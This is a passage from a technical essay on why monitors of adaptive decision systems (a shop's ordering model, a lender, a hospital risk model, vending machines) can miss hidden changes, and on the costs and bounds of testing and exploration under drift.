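Judging a decision requires knowing what the alternatives would have yielded. If nobody has tried them, the model can estimate their yields, but it is then evaluated partly using its own estimates. The regret monitor in the shop's table has this problem. Under a greedy policy, the two estimates it compares are always the same one, so it reports zero regret every day, and would do so even if a large order would earn 1,000.

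Suppose the owner asks how much the model has saved her compared with ordering large every day. According to the model, each small order earns 2 more than a large one, a saving of 730 over the year. In fact she would have earned 606 more by ordering large every day.

The lender could make a similar mistake by filling in the 400 missing outcomes with its model's own predictions. The model predicted that all 400 applicants would default, so all 400 predictions would count as correct. Adding the 570 correct approvals would give a measured accuracy of 97%, higher than the 95% measured on real outcomes alone. The model's true accuracy across all applicants is 61%.

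Model-based figures are still useful for planning. Parikh and colleagues use the current model to estimate the loss from a test before running it, but they keep this estimate separate from the real loss, which can exceed it by an amount that depends on the model's errors. They also note that standard methods for designing experiments usually assume that the data come from the same model used to rank the candidates. If that model is already out of date, its ranking will be too.

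### Where these systems come to rest

Game theory and machine learning each have a concept that helps explain why a system can stay in this state. The shop resembles what Levine and Fudenberg call a self-confirming equilibrium in game theory, because its model is wrong only about an order it never places. This concept adds an account of incentives to the four conditions, since the owner has no reason to act differently and sees nothing that would give her one. A monitor that compares forecasts with events tests only whether beliefs match what happens, so every self-confirming equilibrium passes, including the bad ones.

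The machine-learning definition concerns refitting. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of the data when model θ is in use, and let ℓ(*Z*; θ) be the loss, or penalty, that model θ incurs on a data point *Z*. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if

θ\* ∈ argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* is drawn from *D*(θ\*)

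In words, if the system collects data while using θ\* and then searches for the model that best fits those data, it will find none that fits better than θ\*. The model may still make errors, as long as no other available model makes smaller ones on the same data. This condition is weaker than self-confirming equilibrium, which requires beliefs to be correct about what happens. It also explains the result of the shop's fifth monitor, which tests for performative stability by comparing the old model with the refitted one.

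At the shop, θ is a pair of estimates, one for each order size, and the loss is the squared forecast error. When the shop uses the pair (10, 8), it places only small orders, so the expected loss of any pair depends only on its first number and is lowest when that number is 10, whatever the second number is. The pair (10, 8) is therefore stable. The correct pair on day 365, (10, 15.30), is also stable, and would lead the shop to order large and forecast the result exactly. Both pairs have zero forecast error when in use, but the shop would earn 5.30 a day more with the correct one.

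For the simplified airline, a forecast of *x* produces full-fare sales of *x* − 10, or zero if *x* is below 10. Only a forecast of zero is stable, because only it produces the sales it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from *performative optimality*, which means having the lowest loss once the model's own effect on the data is counted. If the loss is forecast error, the zero forecast is also performatively optimal, because it has no error, while every forecast of 10 or more is off by 10. The zero forecast ruins revenue, so the airline would have to choose its model by revenue to avoid it.

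A more careful system might test its model for errors and switch to another if it fails. *Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015) analyses an agent that does this. The agent has several models and, because the current one may be wrong, keeps applying a statistical test to incoming data, which its own policy influences. Cho and Kasa found that as the agent updates its estimates in smaller and smaller steps, one model comes to be used almost all the time. That model has passed tests on data that its own policy helped to generate, as the shop's model would every day, but this does not prove that its policy is the best.

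### When a good model looks wrong

The opposite error, a *false failure*, occurs when a monitor reports that a sound model has stopped working. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes how this happens in medicine. A model predicts which patients are likely to have a bad outcome, staff act on the warning, and the outcome is prevented, so the prediction looks wrong. The model therefore appears to degrade faster when it and the treatment are better.

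Say a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a crisis, which is correct if they get only ordinary care. The staff give all of them extra care, which prevents half of the crises, so 20 patients have one instead of 40. In a comparison of predictions with outcomes, the model overstates the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital refits the model to these data, it will give the next 100 such patients a risk of 20%. If the hospital gives extra care only to patients with a risk above 30%, these patients won't receive it, and 40 of them will have a crisis.

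Unlike lock-in, this mistake produces the evidence needed to correct it, since the 40 crises will push the estimate back up. The hospital could then alternate between a correct warning and a false reassurance. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model, so that it estimates 40% without extra care and 20% with it. This solves the immediate problem, but if every patient with a warning gets extra care, the hospital gets no new data on how those patients do with ordinary care, and the 40% estimate rests on older data each year.

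A change in the mix of cases can also cause a false alarm. A model may make more errors because harder cases are arriving, even though the relation between cases and outcomes has not changed. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several detectors that watch a model's error rate and found that they raised alarms on data streams in which only the mix of inputs had changed. The usual response is to retrain the model. In Oda's experiment, retraining after such a change used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

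### When a monitor can be trusted

A monitor's report of "no change" is weak evidence about an action that has no recent results, unless a known formula can determine that action's payoff from the results of other actions. In that case, the monitor is only as reliable as the formula.

Having results is not always enough, because a system that learns as it goes tends to repeat an action where it has done well. Imagine two branches that look the same to the ordering system apart from their past results. At the first, a large order earns 14 and the system places one on 80% of mornings. At the second, it earns 6 and the system places one on 20% of mornings. Over 100 mornings at each branch the records hold 80 results of 14 and 20 of 6, with an average of 12.4. The true average across the branches is 10. Dividing each result by the probability of the action that produced it corrects this:

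(80 × 14 / 0.8 + 20 × 6 / 0.2) / 200 = (1,400 + 600) / 200 = 10

Parikh and colleagues prove that this correction works in general if the probability is never zero and other conditions hold, such as the units being independent. The system must also log the probabilities when it makes each decision. Logging them doesn't help if the system is strictly greedy, because every probability is either one or zero.

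The airline also needs to check whether its policy affects the quantity it measures. Kleywegt and colleagues point out that Littlewood's rule is right if no customers are flexible, discount customers arrive first, and the airline observes all full-fare demand. Under those conditions, measured demand has the same distribution at every protection level. In the table above, full-fare sales fall by ten whenever the airline releases ten more seats, which should make it suspect that its policy is affecting the measurement. But the protection level also falls on every flight, so a steady loss of customers would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two causes, the airline would have to raise and lower the protection level for reasons unrelated to its forecast.

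The remedy for circular scoring is to keep observed outcomes separate from filled-in ones. The lender knows that its model was right about 570 people, wrong about 30, and untested on 400, so it can say that the accuracy is between 57% and 97%. That range includes the true 61%, and its width shows how much the lender doesn't know.

Few monitors can report that a comparison is inconclusive. Oda proposes one that can. It trains two classifiers to predict whether a record comes from an older or a newer batch, the first using only the inputs and the second using the outcome as well. If the inputs alone predict the batch, the mix of cases has changed. If adding the outcome improves the prediction, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The first score measures how much information the inputs give about the batch, and the second measures how much the outcome adds. Because the two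 batches are equally likely, the scores can sum to at most ln 2, or about 0.69. When the first score is above 0.62, the second can be at most about 0.07, so a low second score is almost no evidence that the relation is unchanged. In that range the detector outputs "incomparable", which is a signal to collect new data or choose a new reference batch.

Oda tested the detector on simulated streams and found no false alarms in 40 runs and no missed changes in 30. The detector identified the type of change correctly each time, though it took between 500 and 1,650 records. These results support the claim that it can distinguish the two types of change. The simulations didn't test the "incomparable" output, because none of the simulated changes came near the threshold, and moving the threshold up or down didn't alter any decision.

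The detector also needs outcomes. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 records, the detector found a changed relation 1,000 records later. The lender never receives outcomes for the applicants it declines.

The detector would also miss the shop's problem if its input were order size, the obvious choice. Suppose the original study had equal numbers of small and large orders, and the past year's orders are all small. The first score is then about 0.22, far below the threshold of 0.62, which it would pass only if about 97% of the orders in the study had been large. The second score is zero because there are no new large orders to compare with the old ones. The detector would report at most a change in the mix of inputs, and in Oda's experiment that result meant keeping the current model.

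The fix is to compare the batches separately for each action. On day 365, the monitor should report "no change" for small orders, whose old and new batches match, and "incomparable" for large orders, which have no new batch to compare with the old one.

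## What it costs to detect a hidden change

To find out whether large orders now earn more, the shop's owner has to place some. If nothing has changed since the study, each large order will earn her 8 instead of 10, a loss of 2.

Control theorists call this kind of problem *dual control*, where an action both regulates the outcome and produces information. Parikh and colleagues trace this approach to a 1960 paper by Feldbaum. A large order may earn less than a small one, but the owner also learns what large orders are now worth. In principle, the owner could list every way demand might change, give each a probability, and compute the plan with the highest expected earnings, which would automatically include the right amount of testing. But the plan is only as good as the list and the probabilities, and an owner whose model is out of date has reason to doubt both. Much of the research is therefore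 about how much testing any method needs and how well simpler rules perform. Here a *test* means a departure that produces a new result for an untried or rarely tried action.

### Few tests leave long gaps

Suppose the large order always earns 8, and a policy tests it 20 times in 10,000 days. However the tests are spaced, at least one stretch without a test lasts 475 days or more. If the large order were instead the best action only during that stretch, the policy would miss the entire change.

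Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, turned this observation into a lower bound that covers random policies and noisy results. Let *R*(stable) be a policy's expected regret over *T* periods in a world that never changes. Let *R*(changed) be its expected regret if a poor action becomes the best one for a single stretch, at a time chosen at random. For policies that test the poor action neither extremely rarely nor extremely often,

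*R*(changed) ≥ *C* × *T* / *R*(stable)

The constant *C* depends on the payoffs. It is larger when the changed action gains a bigger advantage, and smaller when a single result gives clearer evidence of the change.

The proof divides the *T* periods into equal blocks and puts the change in one of them at random. If the policy makes *N* tests in the stable world, a typical block contains only a small share of them. Until the policy makes a test in the changed block, it gets the same results as in the stable world and behaves the same way. Even one or two tests there give only weak evidence, because the results are noisy. Garivier and Moulines choose a block length proportional to *T*/*N*, short enough that the tests in a typical block can't reliably reveal the change. The policy therefore misses the new action's advantage for much of the block. Each test also adds a fixed amount of regret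 in the stable world, so a policy with low regret there can't have made many tests.

The best algorithms designed for a fixed world have regret that grows only as the logarithm of *T* while the world stays fixed. The bound implies that their regret after a change can be of order *T*/log *T*, because they have almost stopped testing. Leaving out the constants, log *T* is about 9 over 10,000 periods, and *T*/log *T* is about 1,090. Over a million periods, the figures are about 14 and 72,000.

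A policy can reduce its regret after a change by incurring more regret when nothing changes. The product of the two regrets is at least *CT*, so at least one of them must be √(*CT*) or more. If *C* is 1, that is 100 over 10,000 periods and 1,000 over a million. A policy that keeps regret after a change to order √*T* must incur regret of at least that order when nothing changes.

### The price of detecting one change

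Parikh and colleagues give a more direct bound for a single hidden change. With no tests at all, as the example of the two towns showed, an alarm can do no better than guessing. Their theorem adds the tests. Let α and ϑ again be the highest acceptable chances of a false alarm and of a missed change, and let *p* be the least that a test costs if nothing has changed. Any strategy that meets both limits then has

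expected loss if nothing has changed ≥ *p* × (1 − α − ϑ)

To see why, run the shops in the two towns with the same random draws, so that any small order earns the same amount in both. Their records stay identical until the first large order. In runs without a large order, the alarm must behave the same way in both towns. The chance of an alarm can therefore differ between the towns by at most the chance that the shop places a large order. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real change, has a difference of 0.85. The owner must therefore test with a probability of at least 0.85, and her expected loss if nothing has changed is at least

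2 × 0.85 = 1.7

If results had no noise, she could achieve exactly this. She would place one large order with probability 0.85 and raise the alarm if it earned more than 8. In the remaining 15% of cases, she would raise the alarm at random one time in three. Her false-alarm rate would be 0.15 / 3 = 5% and her power 0.85 + 0.05 = 90%. This scheme is impractical, but it shows that no stronger bound can hold in general.

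Detecting a change costs more when earnings are noisy. Suppose a large order's earnings vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 3.8, and the owner wants to detect a rise from 8 to 13 with the same error rates. She needs about five large orders, according to the standard formula for comparing two means. If the shop hasn't changed, those orders would cost her a total of 10, about six times the bound.

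A limit on spending also limits detection. Suppose the owner reviews her policy twelve times a year and accepts an expected loss of 0.1 at each review. Each test is a large order that costs 2, so she can place one with a probability of at most 5% per review, which gives an average of at most 12 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.6 tests a year. Parikh and colleagues prove that the power of any alarm is at most its false-alarm rate plus this number, or 65% if the false-alarm rate is 5%. The actual limit is 51%, because the chance that she tests at all during the year is 46%. No statistical method can raise this limit. To reach 90% power, she has to spend more or accept more false alarms.

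### How often the shop should test

A variant of the shop in which demand changes suddenly instead of drifting shows how to balance these costs. About once in 500 days, a change raises the large order's earnings from 8 to 13, while the small order still earns 10. The owner needs five large orders to be sure of the change, and she places a large order on a fraction *e* of days.

While nothing has changed, testing costs her 2*e* a day on average. After a change, she takes about 5/*e* days to collect five results and loses 3 on each. Spread over the 500 days between changes, this delay costs 3 × (5/*e*) / 500 = 0.03/*e* a day. The total daily cost is therefore roughly

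2*e* + 0.03/*e*

| Share of days with a large order | Cost of tests per day | Cost of delay per day | Total per day | Days to detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 100 |
| 0.122 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 41 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 10 |

The total cost is lowest near *e* = 0.12, or about one large order every eight days, where the two costs are equal. At that rate, the owner pays about 0.49 a day and takes about 41 days to notice a change. If she never tested, she would lose 3 a day from the first change on.

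This illustration holds only for rare changes. It ignores false alarms and counts every test as a loss of 2, although a large order placed after the change gains 3. These errors are small when detection takes 41 days out of 500, but larger in the top row, where detection takes half the average time between changes.

The best testing rate varies with the square root of the rate of change. If changes came once in 2,000 days instead of once in 500, the owner would halve her testing to about 6% of days and her cost to about 0.24 a day, but she would take about 82 days to notice a change. Even in a very stable market, the best rate isn't zero if the shop will run indefinitely, because an undetected change would cost it 3 a day forever.

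### Four ways to schedule the tests

The owner's calculation required knowing how often demand changes and by how much. Practical methods need less information, but each depends on its own assumptions.

| Method | When it tests | How old results lose influence | What the user must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant random testing | On randomly chosen days, at a fixed rate | They don't, unless the user adds a rule for this | A suitable rate |
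| Uncertainty bonus with discounted data | When results for an action become too old | Gradually, or when they leave a fixed window | The largest possible payoff, and roughly how many changes to expect |
| Scheduled tests with a change detector | At fixed intervals | All at once, after an alarm | Changes are large enough and far enough apart to detect |
| Bounded randomized experiment | In a chosen sample, during a set period | They count for less than the new test results | The sample is informative about everyone else |

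**Constant random testing** is the simplest method to run. A common version, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest average result so far. Unlike the original shop, it never stops collecting results for large orders, but this does not correct its estimate quickly. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that the old results can outweigh the new ones for a long time.

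Suppose the variant shop has tested on 10% of days for 1,000 days, and its 100 large orders have an average payoff of 8. The payoff then rises to 13. The average won't reach 10 until the shop has placed another 67 large orders, which takes about 670 days. Testing on 20% of days would have taken about as long, because the shop would have had 200 old results and needed about 133 new ones to outweigh them. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for any value of ε, a single badly timed change can reduce the average payoff per period over the whole run by at least an eighth of the highest possible payoff. Giving old results less weight helps, but only if the shop has new results to replace them.

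**An uncertainty bonus** makes the timing of tests depend on the record. The algorithm gives each action a score, equal to its average plus a bonus that is larger when it has fewer results, and takes the action with the highest score. This rule is called an upper confidence bound, or UCB. In the discounted version that Garivier and Moulines analyse, a result counts for a little less each day, and the bonus is

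2*B* √(ξ log *n* / *N*)

Here *N* is the discounted number of results for the action, *n* is the discounted number for all actions, *B* is the largest possible payoff and ξ is a constant. If results lose 1% of their weight each day, ten large orders placed 300 days ago now count for about half an order. Their average stays at 8, but the bonus is more than four times what it was when they were new. Eventually the large order's score passes the small order's, and the shop places a large order.

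It is hard to decide how quickly to discard old results. Garivier and Moulines also analyse a version that uses only the results inside a moving window. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, their formula gives a window of about 300 days for a 10,000-day run with four changes, and about 150 days for one with sixteen. The user must know the length of the run and the number of changes to apply the formula. With that knowledge, both versions come within a logarithmic factor of the √*T* lower bound.

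A bonus without forgetting can also miss a change. In one of Mendelson and Tadmor's examples, two actions give no reward for 190 rounds, after which one starts giving 0.38 and the other 1. The algorithm happens to try the 0.38 action first, which raises that action's score above the other's, so the algorithm keeps choosing it for the rest of the run.

Erasing the record at regular intervals is a cruder way to forget. Mendelson and Tadmor show that restarting *d* times to prepare for *d* changes can multiply the worst-case regret by about √*d* when nothing changes. An algorithm that restarts 16 times could have about four times the worst-case regret.

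**A change detector** lets a system keep its records until there is evidence of a change. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, combine an ordinary learning algorithm with a detector and a schedule of forced tests. At the start of each cycle, the system takes every action on a short list once, then lets the learning algorithm choose until the next cycle. After each forced test, the detector compares the average result before and after each possible date of a change. If a change at one of these dates explains the results much better than a single unchanged average, the system erases all its records and restarts the learning algorithm. It also tests more often after each restart, because each alarm suggests that the world is less stable than it seemed.

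The user doesn't need to know how many changes to expect, but the guarantee holds only if every change alters the average result of at least one action on the list and there is enough time between changes. In the variant shop, a forced large order every eight days would give the detector five results in 40 days. If the detector needs five results from before a change and five from after, successive changes must be at least 80 days apart.

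An earlier method called MASTER can also be added to an existing learning algorithm, but it looks for change by checking whether the algorithm's losses exceed the theoretical limit for a stable environment. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, its thresholds are too high to detect changes in runs of practical length. They also say that a recently discovered error invalidates the published proof of its guarantees.

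Detectors work best when the world changes in jumps. Keskin and Zeevi's *Chasing Demand* studies a seller who sets prices while demand changes, either smoothly or in bursts. The best achievable regret is much smaller with bursts because the seller can detect a large jump and then relearn demand, even though one burst can make all the earlier data worthless. Gradual changes can be practically undetectable and still add up to a large loss. For bursts, Keskin and Zeevi's policy repeatedly tests for a change. For smooth change, they use a moving window or gradually decaying weights. Their results assume that demand is a straight-line function of price and that the total amount of change over the run is limited.

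Change in the original shop is smooth, with the large order gaining only 0.02 a day. The number of tests needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If five large orders are enough to detect a rise of 5, detecting a rise of 1 takes about 125.

**A bounded experiment** is useful when one operator runs many similar units. Parikh and colleagues fix the sample of units, the dates and the random assignment of actions before the experiment begins, while all other units follow the current policy. They use the model to estimate the cost in advance and allow only experiments that fit the budget. Because the assignment probabilities don't depend on the results, the simple average of the results for each tested action is an unbiased estimate for the sample. When an algorithm chooses its tests based on the record, the averages need the reweighting described earlier.

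Suppose the variant shop belongs to a chain of 100 branches where demand changes on the same day. Five branches could each place one large order on a single day, and the owner would have all five results by evening. The orders would cost 10 in total if demand had not changed. The earlier calculation gives a total daily cost of 2*E* + 3/*E*, where *E* is the number of tests a day across the chain. This cost is lowest at about 1.2 tests a day, which cuts the delay to about four days. The daily cost falls from 0.49 for a shop on its own to about 0.05 for each branch.

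That saving depends on the branches being alike. If demand rises in only ten of them, a sample from the other ninety will miss it. Parikh and colleagues also assume that an action at one unit doesn't affect results at another. Two stores with the same customers would break this assumption, because a large order at one could reduce sales at the other. Finally, the budget limits only the model's estimate of the cost, and the real loss can exceed that estimate.

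### An inspector who sees only what she inspects

The same problem arises for a regulator looking for violations. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector whose environment switches unpredictably between high and low risk. Violations occur only when the risk is high, and she finds out about them only by inspecting. If she finds one, she knows the risk is high. If she inspects and finds none, she thinks high risk is less likely than before.

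Che and colleagues compare an inspector who ignores her data with a "myopic" one, who uses the data but inspects only when this is worth its immediate cost. In the long run, the myopic inspector does no better. As a simplified example, suppose a day's inspection costs 0.3 and prevents an expected loss of 1 if the risk is high. If the risk is high half the time on average, an inspector who ignores her data inspects every day and pays 0.3 each time. The myopic inspector inspects when she puts the probability of high risk above 0.3, so she also pays 0.3 a day until a run of clean results brings her probability down to 0.3. If she then stopped inspecting, it would drift back up, so she inspects just often enough to keep it at 0.3. At that probability, a day without inspection has an expected loss of 0.3, the same as the cost of inspecting, so skipping inspections saves her nothing.

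The optimal inspector keeps inspecting even when her probability is below 0.3, at a small immediate loss, because she values the information. If inspecting half the time holds her probability at 0.2, her average daily cost is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. She never stops completely, since the risk can return at any time. Rothschild's seller, by contrast, could rationally stop testing for good because his market did not change.

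Potential violators may also respond to inspections. Che and colleagues find that the optimal inspector inspects more than her immediate costs justify because she wants to learn, which deters some violations. But the benefit disappears if the violators can see the same data, because they can then work out when she is least worried. All three inspectors end up with the same expected loss.

One example is New York City's search for illegally divided housing. Inspectors found conditions serious enough to order people out in 13% of the cases they followed up before the city used predictive data, and in more than 70% afterwards. The increase is strong evidence that the model found dangerous buildings, but it can't show whether danger was growing in the buildings that inspectors no longer visited.

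### The case against testing

A test can harm whoever receives the action that looks worse on current evidence. At the shop, the only harm is lost money. In a hospital, a patient might get an inferior treatment so that doctors can learn something that helps later patients. This conflict is clear in Parikh and colleagues' results, where much of an experiment's benefit goes to units that take no part in it. A lower average loss does not show that it is fair to expose those selected to the harm.

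One argument for testing is that the current policy may also be doing harm, which nobody will discover without a test. In the 100-branch chain, not testing after a change costs 300 a day, while an experiment costs 10 once if nothing has changed. This argument is strongest when the same people share the costs and benefits, as the branches of one company do. It is weaker when the person tested gains nothing, has not agreed to take part, or might suffer an injury that no later benefit can undo.

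The expected harm also depends on how old the evidence is. In the variant shop, the probability that a change has occurred reaches 40% after about 255 days without a test. The expected payoff of a large order is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10, the same as for a small order. A branch chosen for a test that day would have no expected loss, and an owner whose model allowed for change would soon test without any special rule. These conclusions depend on knowing that changes are improvements. If the large order's payoff were equally likely to rise or fall by 5, its expected payoff would stay at 8 however long she waited.

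The cost also depends on how the operator tests. An exploring algorithm can impose a loss on any unit at any time, with no limit on the total. An experiment confines losses to a known sample and period, so the operator can exclude units that a bad result would ruin. In Parikh and colleagues' vending-machine simulation, unlimited exploration cost far more than experiments when stocking mistakes were expensive and nothing had changed.

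Sometimes it is better not to test. Parikh and colleagues prove that no strategy can beat the existing policy while its model is correct. The owner can't rely on this result alone, because her records look the same whether or not the large order has changed. But if the same action is best under every possibility consistent with her existing data, a test would cost money without improving her decision. For example, the till's record of when the shelf emptied might show that demand is still too low for a large order to be profitable. Testing may also be pointless if the wrong action costs very little, or if the change is likely to reverse before she can use the result.

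A short future has a similar effect. Suppose the variant shop will close in 150 days. By the same rough accounting, an owner who never tests can expect to lose about 67 to an undetected change. If she places a large order on one day in ten, the tests cost 30 and reduce that expected loss by about 30, so she only breaks even. No other steady rate does better, and with less than 150 days left, she should not test at a steady rate.

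## Computer simulations, where the true payoffs are known

A programmer who simulates the shop has to set a payoff for every order size, so on day 365 she can look up the true payoff of a large order, 15.30, and see that the five monitors reported a false success. She can also run several policies through the same year and compare their earnings, which nobody can do with a real shop.

But the programmer also decides what changes, how fast, and whether the change affects the actions the policy takes. These choices can largely determine the result. If she made small orders earn less whenever large orders earned more, a shop that only refitted its model would do much better than the original shop. A simulation can show how a method performs under a particular kind of drift, but not how common that drift is in practice.

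### A fleet of vending machines

The vending-machine study by Parikh and colleagues simulates hidden drift with 999 machines in nine zones. Each day for 1,024 days, the operator chooses one of six order quantities for each machine. Demand at a machine is low, medium or high, but the operator doesn't observe which. The operator's model is based on the original mix of the three levels.

The mix then changes in two corner zones. Demand falls in one, and the sales records show the drop. In the other, demand rises above the quantity the machines stock, so the increase doesn't appear in the records. The simulated worlds differ in how the change is split between these corners and in how fast it happens. In the "hidden" worlds, all of the change is in the corner where demand rises. Half of the change takes between two and about 230 days, depending on the world.

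A sparse shift affects only the two corners, while in a broad shift demand also rises in the other seven zones. A mistake, meaning an order that doesn't sell, is cheap when the goods can be sold for four more days, and expensive when they last one day and cost more to store and throw away. Combining five speeds, five splits, two breadths and two costs gives 100 worlds, and there are 20 more in which nothing changes.

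Parikh and colleagues compare six strategies. The baseline is a fixed policy that never updates its model. Passive refitting re-estimates each zone's mix of demand levels every day, using only the results of ordinary orders. Two strategies, the discounted UCB method described earlier and Thompson sampling, explore on all machines. Thompson sampling adds a random error to each estimate and picks the order with the highest total. The errors are larger for orders with fewer past results, so the strategy sometimes tries those orders.

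The last two strategies run experiments. The main one has a review every 28 days, when it can assign random order quantities to some machines for a day. The budget for each review is the model's estimate of the cost of trying all six quantities in three zones for one day. The other strategy has weekly reviews, each with a quarter of that budget, and runs a test only if the model predicts that the gain will exceed the cost.

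The table gives the median gain or loss of each of the first five strategies compared with the fixed policy. The last column instead gives the result for a single world.

| Strategy | Broad hidden shift, expensive mistakes | Sparse hidden shift, expensive mistakes | Broad shift, cheap mistakes, all splits | No change, expensive mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive refitting | +51% | +16% | +3% | +1% |
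| Discounted UCB | +35% | −5% | +3% | −26% |
| Thompson sampling | +50% | −42% | −7% | −95% |
| Experiments | +72% | +11% | +3% | −1% |

In the first column, the experimenting strategy earned 172 for every 100 earned by the fixed policy, 21 more than passive refitting. That lead is larger than usual. It occurred at the middle of the five speeds, where half the change takes about 23 days. For every 100 earned by the fixed policy, the lead was 10 at the next slower speed and at most 5 at the other three. Parikh and colleagues attribute the lead to delay, since passive refitting follows a continuing drift but lags behind it. After a very fast shift, the refitted model presumably has most of the 1,024 days left to catch up.

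One of the two experimenting strategies earned the most in 16 of the 25 worlds with broad shifts and expensive mistakes, and Thompson sampling earned the most in 8. Only 10 of those 16 leads and 6 of those 8 exceeded 2%. Thompson sampling did best when the shift was slow. These counts depend on which worlds the researchers chose to include, so they don't mean that an operator has a 64% chance of doing best with experiments.

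The comparison may also favour experiments over exploration. Parikh and colleagues chose some of the main experimenting strategy's settings using nine of the 25 worlds in each group. They ran each exploring strategy with one setting throughout, and chose UCB's setting in the worlds where shifts were sparse and mistakes did little harm. An exploring strategy tuned for more harmful mistakes might have lost less.

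When mistakes carried small penalties, no strategy gained more than 1% over the fixed policy after a sparse shift, or more than 4% after a broad one. The fixed policy already stocked the machines nearly to capacity, so it could serve much of the extra demand without learning about it.

### Why passive refitting often worked

Passive refitting gained 51% in worlds where the records contained no results for the orders that had become more profitable. Refitting made no difference in the shop example because the shop estimates each order separately, whereas the vending-machine model links the payoffs of different orders.

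Suppose another shop has quiet days and busy days. A small order earns 9 on a quiet day and 10 on a busy one, and a large order earns 4 and 14. At first 40% of days are busy, so small orders average 9.4 and large orders would average 8. Later, small orders average 9.8. If the shop knows the four payoffs, it can work out that 80% of days are now busy, and that a large order is worth

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 14 = 12

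The shop has identified the payoff without placing a large order. The original shop can't, because its small order earns 10 whatever the demand.

The vending machines have three demand levels, so calculating the share of each requires three independent equations. One is that the shares add up to 100%. In the corner with rising demand, the fixed policy's ordinary orders supplied only one more. In one broad-shift world with expensive mistakes, the true mix was 5% low, 25% medium and 70% high, but the refitting method would estimate about 3%, 32% and 65% even with perfect averages for the ordinary orders. The error did no harm because both mixes led to the same order in all 20 situations that the model distinguishes.

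These results depend on giving the refitting method the correct earnings for each order at each demand level. In the example, suppose a rival has opened nearby, and a large order now earns only 9 on busy days. A large order then earns 8 on average, but the shop still calculates 12. The shop would correct this overestimate once it placed a large order, but an underestimate could persist, as in a fixed world.

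Sharing data between zones could also reduce gains. The passive strategy in the table gives results from neighbouring zones half weight. After a sparse hidden shift where mistakes caused large losses, it gained 17% at the middle speed with sharing and 33% without. The neighbouring zones hadn't changed, so their data made the estimates for the changed zone worse. The experimenting strategy had a similar problem, since two of its three tests were in zones the shift did not reach.

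In earlier simulations by Parikh and colleagues, in which zones shared no data, lock-in occurred even with structural refitting. With 27 machines, the refitting method got stuck on an inferior policy when the researchers replaced random sales with their expected values, as they also did for the results in the table. When they simulated each machine's random demand instead, the method moved off that policy. Its median result was 17.7% higher, and the advantage of experiments over refitting fell to between 0.8% and 4.5%. Chance variation in sales presumably changed the estimates enough for the method to try different orders. Using expected values can therefore exaggerate lock-in in a small fleet. With 999 machines, simulating random demand changed the gap between experiments and refitting by no more than 2%.

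### Losses when nothing has changed

In worlds that did not change and where mistakes greatly reduced payoffs, the main experimenting strategy earned about 2% less than passive refitting at four of the five speed settings. This was close to the 1.4% to 1.8% loss its model had predicted. UCB earned 16% to 30% less than the fixed policy, and Thompson sampling earned 87% to 96% less. When mistakes had little effect on payoffs, UCB and Thompson sampling earned only about 3% and 9% less, respectively.

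Parikh and colleagues also measured how often each strategy went bankrupt in a fleet of 27 machines. Each strategy began with thirty days' average profit, paid a daily fee equal to 90% of average daily profit, and went bankrupt if its balance stayed negative for ten days in a row. With sparse shifts and expensive mistakes, UCB went bankrupt in 86% of runs and Thompson sampling in 41%, compared with 14% for the fixed policy, 12% for experiments and 7% for passive refitting. The choice of strategy mattered much less with broad shifts, where all six went bankrupt in 20% to 26% of runs.

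The model was useful for estimating the losses from testing and deciding whether to test at all, but less useful for choosing between tests. After a broad hidden shift, when mistakes caused large losses, a strategy that ranked a list of tests by predicted gain had a median gain of 72%, about the same as the 73% for a strategy that picked at random from the same list.

Experiments also helped less when the shift was temporary. With 27 machines, a broad hidden shift and expensive mistakes, experiments outperformed passive refitting by 25% after a single permanent shift. That advantage fell to 9% when demand switched between the old and new patterns every 512 days, to 2% when it switched every 256 days, and to zero when it switched every 128 days.

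### When frequent change makes searching less worthwhile

Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, question the common view that organisations should explore more when their environment changes. Change makes existing knowledge less useful, but continuing change also makes new knowledge out of date, so the benefit of finding a better option may not last long enough to justify the search.

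For example, suppose a firm has to spend 20 days trying poor options to find a better one, at a cost of 0.1 a day, or 2 in total. The better option then earns an extra 0.2 a day. If it stays better for 400 days, the firm earns an extra 80. If it stays better for only six days, the firm earns an extra 1.2, which is less than the cost of the search, so it would have done better not to search. In the earlier calculation for the variant shop, more frequent change called for more testing, but that calculation applied only to rare changes that lasted much longer than it took to detect them.

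Posen and Levinthal test the argument with a simulated organisation that chooses repeatedly among ten options. Each option has its own probability of success, which the organisation estimates by averaging all of that option's past results. It usually picks options with high estimates, and a search setting controls how often it picks others. Each period has a fixed chance of a shock, from 0.5% in the calmest changing environment to 32% in the most turbulent. When a shock occurs, each option has a 50% chance of getting a new success probability. An option therefore keeps the same probability for an average of 400 periods in the calmest case and about six in the most turbulent.

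In the simulations, the best amount of search first rises and then falls as shocks become more frequent. Organisations also switch options more often in a changing environment, even with the same search setting. When a favourite option gets worse, its estimated payoff falls towards those of the other options, so the organisation has less reason to stay with it. This is the opposite of lock-in, and it happens because the results of the chosen option reveal the change.

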